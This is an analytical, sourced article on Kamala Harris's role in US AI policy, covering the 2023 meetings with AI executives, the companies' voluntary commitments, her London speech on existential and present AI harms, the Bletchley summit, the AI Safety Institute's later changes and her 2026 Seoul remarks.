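# Kamala Harris's role in US AI policy and her 2023 London speech on AI risk

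## Harris's role in AI policy and the May 2023 meeting with four chief executives

Kamala Harris was US vice president under Joe Biden from January 2021 to January 2025, and became one of the administration's main public voices on artificial intelligence (AI) in the second half of the term. In May 2023 she met the heads of four leading AI companies. That November she gave a speech in London on the risks of AI and represented the United States at an international summit at Bletchley Park. In March 2024 she announced binding rules for federal agencies' use of AI.

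Harris worked on AI policy with almost no authority of her own. Under the Constitution, a vice president presides over the Senate, breaks tied votes there and stands ready to replace the president. Any other work is assigned at the president's discretion. Biden could sign executive orders, which direct the federal government but can be canceled by a later president. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) could issue binding instructions to agencies. The Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote technical guidance. The White House science office, led by Arati Prabhakar, advised the president and drafted principles. Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff for policy, coordinated the work.

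The White House science office published the non-binding Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in October 2022. McCabe summarized its principles in the New York Times article *White House pushes tech CEOs to limit risks of AI*: automated systems should protect people's data privacy, shield them from discriminatory outcomes and make clear the reasons for their actions. NIST followed in January 2023 with its AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance for organizations on identifying and reducing the risks of AI systems.

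Biden took a binding step on 30 October 2023 by signing Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*. The order set out eight guiding principles and gave agencies a long list of tasks. A year later, agencies reported finishing more than one hundred of them, according to the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024). President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

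Harris attributed her interest in AI to her earlier jobs. Harris (2023), in *Statement by the Vice President After Meeting with CEOs*, recalled that as attorney general of California she had set up a privacy enforcement unit and worked to protect older people from online scams and women and girls from online harassment. As a senator, she had sat on the Intelligence Committee during its inquiry into Russian interference in the 2016 election. She treated AI largely as a continuation of this work on consumer protection and election security.

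### How much of the policy was hers

Biden used the executive order to create a White House AI Council, with members from across the agencies and the deputy chief of staff for policy as chair, according to Akin Gump's *President Biden Issues Long-Awaited Artificial Intelligence (AI) Executive Order* (2023). Bruce Reed held that post. Common Sense Media, which later hired Reed, credited him in *White House AI Chief Bruce Reed to Head Common Sense AI* with leading the "government-wide policy effort" behind both the order and the companies' voluntary commitments. The group had reason to praise its new hire, but the description fits the job Biden gave him. Biden was closely involved too. Fortune (2023) reported that he met with his aides in the Oval Office to finalize the order, and that the meeting, planned for 30 minutes, lasted 70.

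Bhaskar Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University, made the fullest case for Harris as a leader of the policy in *If Kamala Harris Was the Czar of Anything, It Would Be AI* (2024), an opinion piece in Foreign Policy. He called her the most senior public official involved in the White House's work on AI and wrote that she had suggested bringing the companies together. He cited no document or witness for the suggestion, and he left out the president. He defined a czar as someone with "broad authority to coordinate and direct multiple agencies", and Reed came closest to meeting that definition.

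Chakravorti conceded that Harris never officially held the title of "AI czar". The label spread in May 2023 through conservative outlets. DP Tribune's *Elon Musk mocks vice president's AI role* traced one instance to a Breitbart headline claiming that the White House had given her the title. Musk replied that he would settle for someone able to fix a WiFi router. Legal Insurrection's *VP Kamala Harris Crowned as AI Czar* (2023) also used the label. The White House had announced no such appointment. On a press call the evening before the meeting with the chief executives, recorded in the White House's *Background Press Call on New Artificial Intelligence Announcements* (2023), a senior official said only that Harris would lead the meeting. Trump later created such a post and chose the investor David Sacks as his czar for AI and cryptocurrency, as LittleSis' *David Sacks has a position (Czar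 for AI and Cryptocurrency)* records.

### The meeting of 4 May 2023

Harris hosted the meeting five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. By McCabe's account, it was the first White House gathering of major AI chief executives since that release. The invitation, which McCabe quoted, came from Prabhakar, Biden's science adviser, and promised a "frank discussion" of the current and near-term dangers that each side saw in AI. It also conveyed Biden's expectation that "companies like yours must make sure their products are safe" before release, a line that appears in Reuters' *Google, Microsoft CEOs called to AI meeting at White House* (2023).

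That morning the administration announced three measures, set out in the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New Actions to Promote Responsible AI Innovation* (2023):

- The National Science Foundation would put $140 million into seven new AI research institutes, bringing the total to 25.
- Seven AI developers, including all four companies at the meeting, would open their models to public testing in August at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas.
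- OMB would publish draft guidance on the government's own use of AI for comment that summer. (The draft came out in November.)

None of these resulted from the meeting, which had not yet begun. In O'Brien and Boak's *Biden, Harris meet with CEOs about AI risks*, Heather Frase of Georgetown University said the testing could be a novel way to look for risks, though probably less thorough than a prolonged audit.

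Harris met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sundar Pichai of Google and its parent, Alphabet, in the Roosevelt Room. Nine officials joined her, including Prabhakar, Reed, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, chief of staff Jeff Zients and national security adviser Jake Sullivan. Biden came in briefly and told the executives, "What you're doing has enormous potential and enormous danger." He then posted a video of the remark online. At 12:57 p.m., Kane (2023) relayed the notice to reporters, which described Biden as dropping by a meeting "hosted by Vice President Harris" (*Pool Reports of May 4, 2023*).

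Press accounts of the meeting's length differ. Reuters' *Biden meets Microsoft, Google CEOs on AI dangers* (2023) describes a two-hour meeting starting at 11:45 a.m. McCabe wrote "more than an hour", while Legal Insurrection reproduced a nearly identical passage with "roughly two hours", apparently from another version of the same article. The two figures are compatible, but the White House published no end time. The meeting certainly lasted more than an hour and probably lasted about two.

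In its readout, the official summary it released afterwards, the White House listed three topics:

1. how far companies should be open with policymakers and the public about their AI systems
2. how to evaluate and verify that the systems are safe, secure and effective
3. how to protect the systems from malicious actors and attacks

The executives agreed that more work was needed and "committed to continue engaging with the Administration". The White House recorded no specific pledge from any of them. Altman told reporters that "we're surprisingly on the same page on what needs to happen".

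In her own, firmer statement, Harris said companies have an "ethical, moral, and legal responsibility" to ensure that their products are safe and secure, and must comply with existing laws. Those laws include statutes on consumer protection and discrimination, which four federal agencies, including the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division, had promised a week earlier to apply to AI. Enforcement was up to the agencies, since Harris could not bring a case or write a rule herself. She added that the administration was open to new regulation and legislation. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, told O'Brien and Boak that the White House needed to take stronger action.

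### The July meeting and the "two letters" remark

On 12 July 2023 Harris met ten consumer, labor and civil rights leaders in her ceremonial office. They included Liz Shuler of the AFL-CIO, the country's largest labor federation, Maya Wiley of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, and Sneha Revanur, founder of the youth group Encode Justice. The White House's *Readout of Vice President Harris's Meeting* lists the examples they gave of harm that was already happening: scammers using AI against older people, a biased algorithm that kept women from getting job interviews, and automated trackers that pushed warehouse workers to skip breaks. Harris said the idea that the country must pick between innovation and protecting the public was a "false choice".

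The meeting produced no pledges or rules, but it let groups with no product to sell share their views while the administration was still deciding what to do. Shuler told TheGrio (*VP Harris meets with leaders on AI and civil rights concerns*, 2023) that she was pleased to hear the White House acknowledge the urgency. In September, the Center for American Progress (2023) and other groups wrote to Biden and Harris, asking them to use the coming executive order to make the AI Bill of Rights binding on the federal government's own AI systems.

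Most people who remember the July meeting remember Harris's opening remark that "AI is kind of a fancy thing — first of all, it's two letters," clips of which drew wide mockery. Washington Examiner's *Kamala Harris explains AI at meeting* (2023) also quoted her next words: "It's about machine learning. And so the machine is taught." The remark was a clumsy introduction to an ordinary point. The notes in Gaynor (2023), in *Vice Presidential Pool Reports of July 12, 2023*, make clear that she was explaining why the data a system learns from matters, especially for racial bias. Her critics still use the line, as Arama (2026) did in September 2026 in *Kamala's New AI Warning Meets Her Old 'It's Two Letters!' Explanation*.

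### Whether the meeting produced the voluntary commitments

On 21 July 2023 Biden announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had made eight voluntary commitments on AI safety, security and transparency. The companies promised, among other things, to test models for dangerous abilities before release, to share information about risks with governments and each other, to guard their unreleased models against theft, and to develop ways of marking AI-generated sound and images. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple became the sixteenth in July 2024.

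The White House gave Harris much of the credit for the AI companies' pledges. *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives*, its fact sheet for her London trip in November 2023, states that she had convened the chief executives in May, "resulting in voluntary commitments from 15 leading AI companies".

Harris's May meeting was only part of what led to the companies' AI commitments. Some of the substance was already under discussion in April, when Anne Neuberger, the White House's chief cyber adviser, urged companies to consider watermarking AI output, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Meta and other tech firms sign onto White House AI commitments*. Others did most of the work of getting signatures, after the meeting. On 9 June, in Bloomberg Law's *AI Firms Plan New Privacy Commitments Soon, White House Says* (2023), Zients described commitments "that we're working on right now". Later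 that month, the White House said its senior officials were meeting on AI two or three times a week, MeriTalk reported. Bloomberg Government's *Biden Vows to Stay ‘Vigilant’ on AI as Firms Unveil Safeguards* (2023) attributed the result to "months of behind-the-scenes lobbying". Of the 15 companies that made commitments, 11 had not attended the May meeting in the Roosevelt Room.

Still, the meeting probably helped, since all four companies that attended were in the first group to sign. When asked the day before whether the administration trusted the industry, the official on the press call said that part of the aim was to discuss how companies would "fulfill those pledges", meaning their earlier public assurances. Harris ended her statement by looking forward to "follow through". She opened the negotiation at the highest level, and Reed, Zients and their staff negotiated the agreement.

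### Whether the companies kept their promises

The most detailed check is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* by Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025). They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has outsiders test its models, and applied them to all 16 signatories. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs, agreed on about 76%, and settled the rest with their co-authors. The scores are based only on what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024.

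The average score was 53%. The four companies from the May meeting scored highest: OpenAI with 83.3%, Anthropic with 80.0%, Google with 76.7% and Microsoft with 73.3%. Apple, the last to sign, scored lowest with 13.3%.

Results varied widely between commitments. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. The average score was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. (Wang and colleagues also give an average of 22.9% in one place, but 17% fits the individual scores.) The average for rewarding outsiders who report flaws was 34.4%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements with the US AI Safety Institute, the testing body that Harris announced in London. The 92.2% average for marking AI-generated content is inflated because companies that make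 no audio or image models passed automatically. The eight that do make them averaged 83.9%, still the best result for any commitment.

A company that scored zero in this study may still have kept its promise, because a zero means only that the researchers found no public proof. Only one of the eight commitments was about public reporting, and a company may have good reasons to keep quiet about its security. The study also doesn't measure what the companies were doing before they signed, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' practices already fitted the commitments better. The top scores for Harris's four guests are therefore weak evidence that her meeting changed anything.

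The obvious objection to this approach is that the promises are not binding. In July 2023 NPR's *White House and big tech companies release commitments managing AI* pointed out that the White House had no exact plan for holding companies to account. Bloomberg Government noted that the package partly formalized what big AI firms already did, and that they had to report risks such as bias but not eliminate them. The July version covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, which exempted every product the public was using at the time.

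The administration answered that the commitments were a first step. Biden said so on the day, and Zients said in Axios' *Zients says Biden will push for more AI authority* (2023) that Congress would have to pass legislation to give the government "regulatory authority to hold the private sector accountable". The commitments were to last only until regulations on the same issues came into force. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, also called them a valuable first step in CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), but said they "must lead towards future binding regulations".

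The reply was reasonable in 2023, but later events have weakened it. Biden took a second step with Executive Order 14110, but Congress did not pass the law Zients had asked for before Biden left office, and Trump then revoked the order. Wang and colleagues point out that nobody revoked the voluntary commitments, so they outlasted the order despite being the weaker instrument. The Trump administration has since turned to voluntary promises as well, in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026, which the law firm Arnold & Porter described in *What's In A Name?* (2026).

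## What the London speech argued about existential risk and present harm

Harris gave her fullest public account of AI risk at the US Embassy in London on 1 November 2023, the day before she joined the Bletchley summit. The summit focused on "frontier" AI, meaning the most advanced models, which some scientists feared could threaten humanity's existence. Harris said she would "speak more broadly", and she did so mainly by widening the meaning of "safety".

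### The argument

Harris began with the threats that people usually call existential, such as cyberattacks on a scale never seen before and AI-formulated bioweapons that could endanger millions of lives. She accepted that such threats "could endanger the very existence of humanity" and said they "demand global action".

She then turned to threats that are "currently causing harm and which, to many people, also feel existential", and gave four cases:

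- A faulty algorithm gets an older man kicked off his healthcare plan.
- An abusive partner threatens a woman with explicit deepfakes, which are realistic fake images made with AI.
- Biased facial recognition sends a young father to prison for something he did not do.
- A flood of AI-made falsehoods leaves people around the world unable to tell fact from fiction.

After each case, Harris asked whether this was not existential, in turn for the man, the woman, the father's family and democracy. She concluded that AI safety must address the "full spectrum of AI risk", including threats to humanity as a whole and to individuals, communities, institutions and the most vulnerable.

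Written out as premises and a conclusion, the argument runs like this:

1. AI could endanger humanity, and that danger demands action.
2. AI is already ruining individual lives and damaging democracies, and those harms demand action too.
3. "AI safety" should cover every danger from AI that demands action.
4. Therefore, AI safety should cover both the danger to humanity and the present harms.

Harris never stated the third premise, but her argument depends on it. The second premise is easier to defend, at least for individuals. In January 2020, for example, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a father of two, after facial recognition software wrongly matched him to a shoplifter. They held him for about 30 hours.

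Someone could agree that all these dangers demand action but still want different names and institutions for them. Governments do not ask one safety agency to handle both car crashes and nuclear war. Stopping an AI-assisted epidemic takes biologists and people who test models, while reversing a wrongful insurance decision takes auditors, lawyers and a right of appeal. The best defense of Harris's broad definition is that in November 2023 governments were about to attach the words "AI safety" to a summit, new institutes and budgets, and any harm outside the definition risked being left out. That was a good reason to argue over the term, but it does not show that these problems belong under one name or institution.

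The policies she listed in the speech covered the spectrum unevenly. AI developers would have to give the government their safety test results, which bears directly on weapons and cyberattacks. The other policies matched her four cases less closely. A planned program for reporting unsafe AI in hospitals would not clearly cover an insurer that drops a patient. Tools for spotting AI-made images might help voters, but they would be less useful to a woman whose partner threatens her with deepfakes, because she already knows the images are fake. The draft rules on government use of AI applied to federal agencies, not to local police like those who arrested Williams.

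### Misuse, but not loss of control

Both threats to humanity that Harris named involve people deliberately using AI to cause harm. She did not mention loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its makers' intentions and people cannot stop or correct it. Many of the researchers most worried about AI consider this the central danger.

A government can counter misuse by restricting access to dangerous models, requiring better security and prosecuting offenders. These measures do little if the danger comes from the trained system itself, because even a careful and well-meaning developer could cause a disaster. The testing that Harris described could in principle look for both problems, but she cited only misuse as a reason for it.

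### What "existential" means

The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the term "existential risk" in a 2002 paper. He defined it as a risk that could wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically limit its potential. Bostrom sorted risks by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal), and counted only those that are both global and terminal as existential. A car theft, for example, is personal and endurable, while a death is personal and terminal.

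By this standard, Harris used the word "existential" loosely throughout. Three of her four cases are personal, however terrible they are for the person concerned. The fourth might qualify in an extreme form, if false information permanently destroyed democracy everywhere. The threats to humanity, as she described them, do not clearly meet the definition either, because a weapon that endangers millions of people would leave billions alive.

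Harris called the harms to individuals "additional threats", kept them separate from threats to humanity as a whole, and tied each of her questions to a particular victim. She does not claim in the transcript that losing a health plan is as bad as the end of humanity, which would be plainly wrong. But the speech is easy to misread because she moved from saying that these harms "feel" existential to asking whether they are. Her conclusion was about what governments should count as safety. On that reading, a harm can belong on the agenda because it hurts someone badly, even if it hurts few people.

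This is a reasonable position, but "We must manage all these dangers" gives an official no way to set priorities within a limited budget. People who put catastrophic risk first often reason from expected loss, which is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. With about eight billion people alive, a 0.1% chance of extinction works out at eight million expected deaths, not counting future generations. The usual reply is that nobody can measure the 0.1%, whereas wrongful arrests are documented. Much of the dispute is about how far to trust a small probability that no one can check, and Harris did not address that question.

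She could have avoided some of the ranking problem by arguing that present harms make catastrophes more likely. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that existing AI systems may magnify other existential risks, even if nobody builds an uncontrollable superhuman machine. Harris's disinformation example fits this argument well, since a public that cannot agree on basic facts would probably handle a pandemic or an international crisis badly. It is much harder to see how a canceled health plan would contribute. The paper proposes mechanisms but does not estimate how likely they are, so the link is plausible but its strength is unknown.

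### How people read the speech

People interpreted the speech differently. Transformer's *What Kamala Harris means for AI regulation*, a newsletter article from July 2024, focused on her opening remarks about bioweapons, cyberattacks and threats to humanity's existence, citing them as evidence that she took those risks seriously. It called her likely nomination for president "probably a good thing" for advocates of AI regulation.

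Reporters at the time paid more attention to the contrast with the British hosts. A Politico passage reproduced by the campaign group Tech Oversight Project (2024) called the speech "side-eye from Harris" at Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's summit. The Associated Press, in a report carried by PBS, wrote that she urged Britain and other countries to go further and faster and stressed the changes AI was already bringing. The administration seems to have liked this emphasis. The White House's own list of coverage, *In Major Speech, VP Harris Outlines Administration's Vision*, begins with an AP headline ending "Kamala Harris says more must be done right now".

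Researchers who focus on present harms had been making a more combative argument for months. In March 2023 Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors responded to an open letter that called for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. They wrote that people and companies were already causing harm by deploying AI systems, and that it was dangerous to let fantasies of an AI apocalypse distract from that harm. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues later made a similar criticism of policy. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), they argue that influential governance agendas can obscure documented social, political, economic and environmental harms.

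Harris shared these researchers' concern for present harms, but she never said, as they had, that talk of extinction was a distraction, and she opened by agreeing that the danger was real. Her position was closer to that of Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, who answered the complaint about distraction by writing that societies can manage several risks at once. His center had issued a May 2023 statement on extinction risk that Altman and Amodei signed.

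### Whether talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) divides the claim that existential risk is a distraction into several parts and examines each. One is that talk of existential risk feeds hype and investment, and so draws attention away from the harm AI is doing now. This is right only if the talk caused the extra investment and the investment made people neglect present harms. The paper casts doubt on both steps. It suggests a simpler explanation for the first, that ChatGPT attracted the investment and the rapid development that followed made more people worry about existential risk.

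Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested how news headlines about AI affect public opinion in three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants, published in PNAS in 2025. The headlines presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasized its benefits. Participants who saw the catastrophic headlines became more concerned about catastrophic risks, but no less concerned about present harms. Overall, participants were much more worried about immediate risks than catastrophic ones.

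This is good evidence that ordinary readers can hold both worries at once. The experiments were large, and Hoes and Gilardi had registered their plans in advance. But, as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* points out, the result leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and the attention of regulators. An agency with 20 staff, unlike a reader, has to choose what to work on. The experiments support Harris's view that people need not choose between the two concerns, but she was speaking to governments, and the experiments don't settle whether her broad definition would have changed what governments did.

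### Innovation, profit and legislation

In London, Harris also rejected the "false choice" between protecting the public and advancing innovation, a phrase she had already used in July, and said "We can and we must do both." Some measures do both. For example, a hospital is more likely to buy a diagnostic tool if someone has shown that it works. Other measures involve a trade-off, because months of testing delay a product and a small company may struggle to pay for them. Harris gave no example of a rule that would protect people without slowing innovation much, so her statement is better read as a goal than as an argument.

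Harris was blunter about companies, warning that "as history has shown," without regulation and strong oversight, "some technology companies choose to prioritize profit" over their customers' wellbeing, public safety and the stability of democracies. She did not say which companies or what history she meant. The claim is modest because it covers only "some" companies, but it explains why she called the voluntary commitments an initial step and a "minimum — minimum — baseline". GZERO Media later pointed out that Harris had a mixed record with the industry. She had gone after large technology companies over data privacy and sexual images shared without consent, but had also regularly taken money from many of Silicon Valley's top donors.

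Harris proposed legislation "that strengthens AI safety without stifling innovation" and wanted Congress to act swiftly. She also repeated her point from May that existing laws already bound AI companies. But she named no bill and did not say what a new law should require or who should enforce it, so supporters of either strict licensing or light reporting rules could have supported her proposal.

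### The 2024 campaign and 2025

Harris said little about AI when she ran for president. GZERO Media (2024) reported that she and her party barely mentioned it at the Democratic convention in August. The party platform mentioned AI three times, promising investment in research and jobs, military technology to meet future threats, and regulation. Center for American Progress Action, an advocacy group that favored her, quoted her pledge to "continue the commitments set forth in the 2023 AI Executive Order", including protections for workers and consumers. Trump's platform promised to repeal the order.

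Harris was therefore running on continuity, and she did not give voters a detailed plan for the law she had called for in London. Chatham House's *Harris and Trump's shared goal masks a fundamental AI policy divide* (2024) noted some differences between the candidates, especially on competition. It predicted that national security, the aims of the US technology industry and rivalry with China would strongly influence policy whoever won.

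In March 2025, two months after leaving office, Harris spoke at HumanX, an AI conference in Las Vegas. She again argued against treating innovation and safety as opposites, according to Tech Brew (2025). A month earlier, her successor, JD Vance, had dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" at a summit in Paris.

She was slower to take a position on halting AI development. Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (August 2026) listed her among the possible presidential candidates, about half of those asked, who did not respond to questions about Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal.

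### Seoul, October 2026

Harris set out her position on 14 October 2026 at the Asan Institute for Policy Studies in Seoul and published her text the next day. In *American Leadership and the Future of Alliances*, Harris (2026) said that AI posed an existential risk of a scale and complexity the world had not faced since the arrival of nuclear weapons. She listed three dangers: bioweapons that could kill millions, cyberattacks that could paralyze financial, energy and health systems, and loss of control, with AI agents going "rogue, untethered to human oversight". Reuters, in The Straits Times' *Kamala Harris warns window closing for AI safeguards, urges US-China cooperation* (2026), listed "AI-enabled weapons" instead of bioweapons.

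Harris had mentioned two of these three dangers in the London speech, but loss of control was new. She now used "existential" in a sense much closer to the usual one, for dangers on the scale of whole societies or larger, rather than for harms to a single person, such as the loss of a health plan or the wrongful imprisonment.

Her proposals had changed more than her list of dangers. In London she had asked for laws, standards and cooperation, but had not suggested slowing AI development. In Seoul she said she had called for "a slowdown of frontier AI development" to give governments time to set up guardrails. She wanted the US government to require independent monitoring and testing, transparency and an "emergency safety shut-off". She had not mentioned China in London, but now wanted to bring it into talks, both to help slow development and to encourage global testing standards. "There is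 room for cooperation where our interests are aligned," she said in remarks quoted by The Straits Times.

Harris may have gone further elsewhere by proposing a new federal body to oversee AI development and testing, and a treaty with countries including China to regulate dangerous uses of AI and the speed of its development. *Kamala Harris Calls For International AI Standards* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary from the radio station 720 The Voice, attributes both proposals to her, citing The Next Web. They fit what she said in Seoul, but the summary doesn't give a date or place for them and is weak evidence for the details.

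Harris still thought it a mistake to let technology companies police themselves, and she still described voluntary commitments as a starting point. She said the 2023 commitments had become the basis of safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. If so, states have passed some of the legislation she had wanted from Congress. She still wanted guardrails to protect, among other things, privacy and equal access to opportunity, both themes of the London speech.

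According to 720 The Voice, which cites a Forbes report, Harris also maintained that the United States could win the AI race and keep AI safe. That is harder to reconcile with a slowdown than with her 2023 proposals, because a slowdown gives up some speed at the frontier for the sake of safety. The two positions are compatible if China also slows down, or if winning depends more on using AI well than on building the most powerful model first. If China refuses, the United States would face the choice that Harris called false in London, because it would have to decide whether to slow down alone.

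## The Bletchley Park summit and the initiatives announced in London

Harris gave her London speech on the afternoon of 1 November 2023, while the AI Safety Summit was opening at Bletchley Park, about 50 miles away. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had called the summit to agree on next steps for developing frontier AI safely. About 150 people from governments, companies, universities and civil society attended, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). Twenty-eight countries, including China, and the European Union took part.

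Few heads of government came. Biden sent Harris, and Bloomberg News' *Rishi Sunak Finds US Reluctant to Give Ground on AI Safety* (2023) noted that Giorgia Meloni of Italy was the only other G7 leader to join Sunak. Industry was better represented, with Sam Altman, Elon Musk and senior figures from Google and Meta attending.

### Who spoke for the United States

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo spoke for the United States on the first day. Raimondo (2023), in *Remarks by Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo at the AI Safety Summit 2023*, said the dangers of the most advanced AI came from both misuse and "risks these systems may not operate as we intend". So the US delegation raised the problem of control, which Harris left out of her speech that day. Raimondo also announced the US AI Safety Institute and promised a formal partnership with its new British counterpart.

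Harris spoke in London for 15 minutes to about 250 guests, according to *Vice Presidential Pool Reports of November 1, 2023* (Bilbassy-Charters, 2023). She then went to Downing Street, where Sunak told her the speech was "incredibly significant", and stayed for dinner.

Harris reached Bletchley Park shortly before noon on 2 November, the last of the leaders to arrive. *Vice Presidential Pool Reports of November 2, 2023* (Green, 2023) records that she said the summit would make a difference but did not answer a shouted question about whether AI would "exterminate us". She attended two sessions that day, one with other leaders and one that also included company executives and civil society groups. She did not speak while reporters were in the room, and both discussions took place in private.

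Most of what is known about her remarks there comes from the White House. An official told reporters in advance that she would ask leaders to manage the "full spectrum" of risks, which the official described as threats to individuals, communities, institutions and democracy. The official did not mention threats to humanity as a whole, which Harris had included the day before. With the executives present, she was to repeat her warning about profit and argue that workers and civil rights advocates belonged in the discussion.

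Before she left, Harris (2023) said in *Remarks by the Vice President in an Exchange with Reporters* that part of the US role had been to make sure the others considered the "full spectrum of risks". When a reporter asked whether the other leaders had moved toward her view, she replied that the American voice had been "significant" and pointed to the place civil society had gained in the discussions.

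The British summary of the summit gives Harris some support, since it records that participants on both days wanted governments to tackle present harms with the same energy and urgency as frontier risks. But it does not attribute that view to any country, and Sunak had already said on 26 October that work on the frontier should go alongside action on immediate harms. Harris was probably arguing for a position that others already partly accepted.

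### What governments and companies agreed

The participating countries agreed to the Bletchley Declaration on the first day, before Harris arrived. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) recognizes the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or unintentional, from the most capable models. The signatories were particularly concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation, and also listed bias, privacy and human rights among the issues to address.

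The Bletchley Declaration was wide in scope but committed its signatories to little. They resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of frontier risks, develop their own policies in response, support an international research network and meet again in 2024. Each could take a different approach "based on national circumstances". The declaration set no limits on AI development and no penalties. New Zealand joined in October 2024.

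The countries at the summit also backed a report on the state of the science, led by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. It became the International AI Safety Report, first published in full in January 2025.

A smaller group went further on 2 November. Ten countries and the European Union met ten AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, to discuss testing. China was not among them. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records what they accepted:

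- Developers are responsible for testing their models and reducing the risks they find.
- Governments have a growing role in making sure that outsiders also test frontier models built in their countries, both before and after release.
- Governments plan to invest in their own testing staff and methods, work toward shared standards and, where it is safe, share results.

The British hosts summed this up as an agreement to "state-led testing of the next generation of models before they are released". In the more cautious record of the session, governments would act "depending on their circumstances" and under their own laws, and the companies agreed only to support "appropriate" independent testing of their next models. Nobody specified which tests a model had to pass or what would happen if it failed.

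Participants discussed stricter ideas that would have given the testing plan some force, but put them off to later summits. Some suggested turning voluntary commitments into law. Others proposed treating certain models as dangerous until they were proven safe, or letting governments test models early in training.

### Whether the United States upstaged its hosts

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 two days before the summit, and Harris and Raimondo made their announcements on its opening day. Politico's report, which the Tech Oversight Project reproduced, began with the line "Kamala just showed Rishi who's boss." Anand Menon, director of the think tank UK in a Changing Europe, told Bloomberg News that the United States "definitely cut across the summit". He called the timing insensitive because Sunak was trying to show that Britain was in the lead.

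Officials on both sides rejected the charge. A British official told Bloomberg News that Washington had shared its plan for an institute months earlier and that the two governments had timed the announcement to coincide with the summit. Bloomberg News' *Kamala Harris Will Lay Out AI Strategy in London Speech* (2023) quoted Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, as saying the countries were working "hand in glove". Sunak said he was "really pleased" that the Americans had chosen that moment for the order and the speech.

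Advance notice makes sabotage unlikely, but the Americans clearly wanted to use the occasion. Harris's aides told Politico that she meant to present the US approach as a blueprint for every country, including Britain. Bloomberg News reported that she spoke away from the conference to get more press attention, and that her team was pleased with the result. The British still got China's signature alongside those of the United States and the European Union, which was what they most wanted from the summit.

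Politico's report also contains some of the better evidence of Harris's own influence. Several officials said she had pressed colleagues to finish the executive order in time for the trip. One recalled her asking in June for a timeline for getting it done "as fast as possible". These were unnamed officials from her own administration, so they had reason to flatter her. Still, the influence they described, over the schedule more than the content, is plausible for a vice president.

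### The US AI Safety Institute

The US AI Safety Institute was the most substantial of the London initiatives. The White House planned for it to write guidelines and benchmarks for dangerous capabilities and to test models itself, partly by red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to expose its flaws. It would also prepare technical guidance for regulators on watermarking, algorithmic discrimination, transparency and privacy. Harris said it would create "rigorous standards to test the safety of AI models for public use".

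The US AI Safety Institute could not enforce standards because it was part of NIST, which is not a regulator, and it needed a company's consent to examine an unreleased model. In August 2024 it signed its first agreements with companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, which gave its staff access to major new models before and after release. By then Britain and the United States had signed the partnership promised at Bletchley, which *Remarks by U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo* called the "culmination of that commitment". The two countries' institutes later tested models together before release.

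The institute survived Trump's revocation of the executive order, but in June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and narrowed its job. The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) quotes him as saying that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". Lutnick made the center industry's main point of contact for testing and told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". He also told it to look for backdoors in foreign systems and resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad.

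Lutnick dropped discrimination, watermarking, transparency and privacy from the list of tasks, removing the present harms that Harris had argued for adding. He kept cyberattacks and biological weapons, the two threats to humanity that she named in London and that also concerned the summit's organizers.

In fall 2026 the administration renamed the body again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, to match Trump's preferred term for AI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeats the 2025 remit nearly word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI".

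The center still does technical work. NIST lists evaluations of models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Z.ai, further joint work with the British institute, and an agreement to support testing of AI that the federal government buys. In October 2026 the center produced its first benchmark with a company, Scale AI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) described a test of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale tested about 30 leading models and found that they usually answered even when they identified a question as one that might be dangerous.

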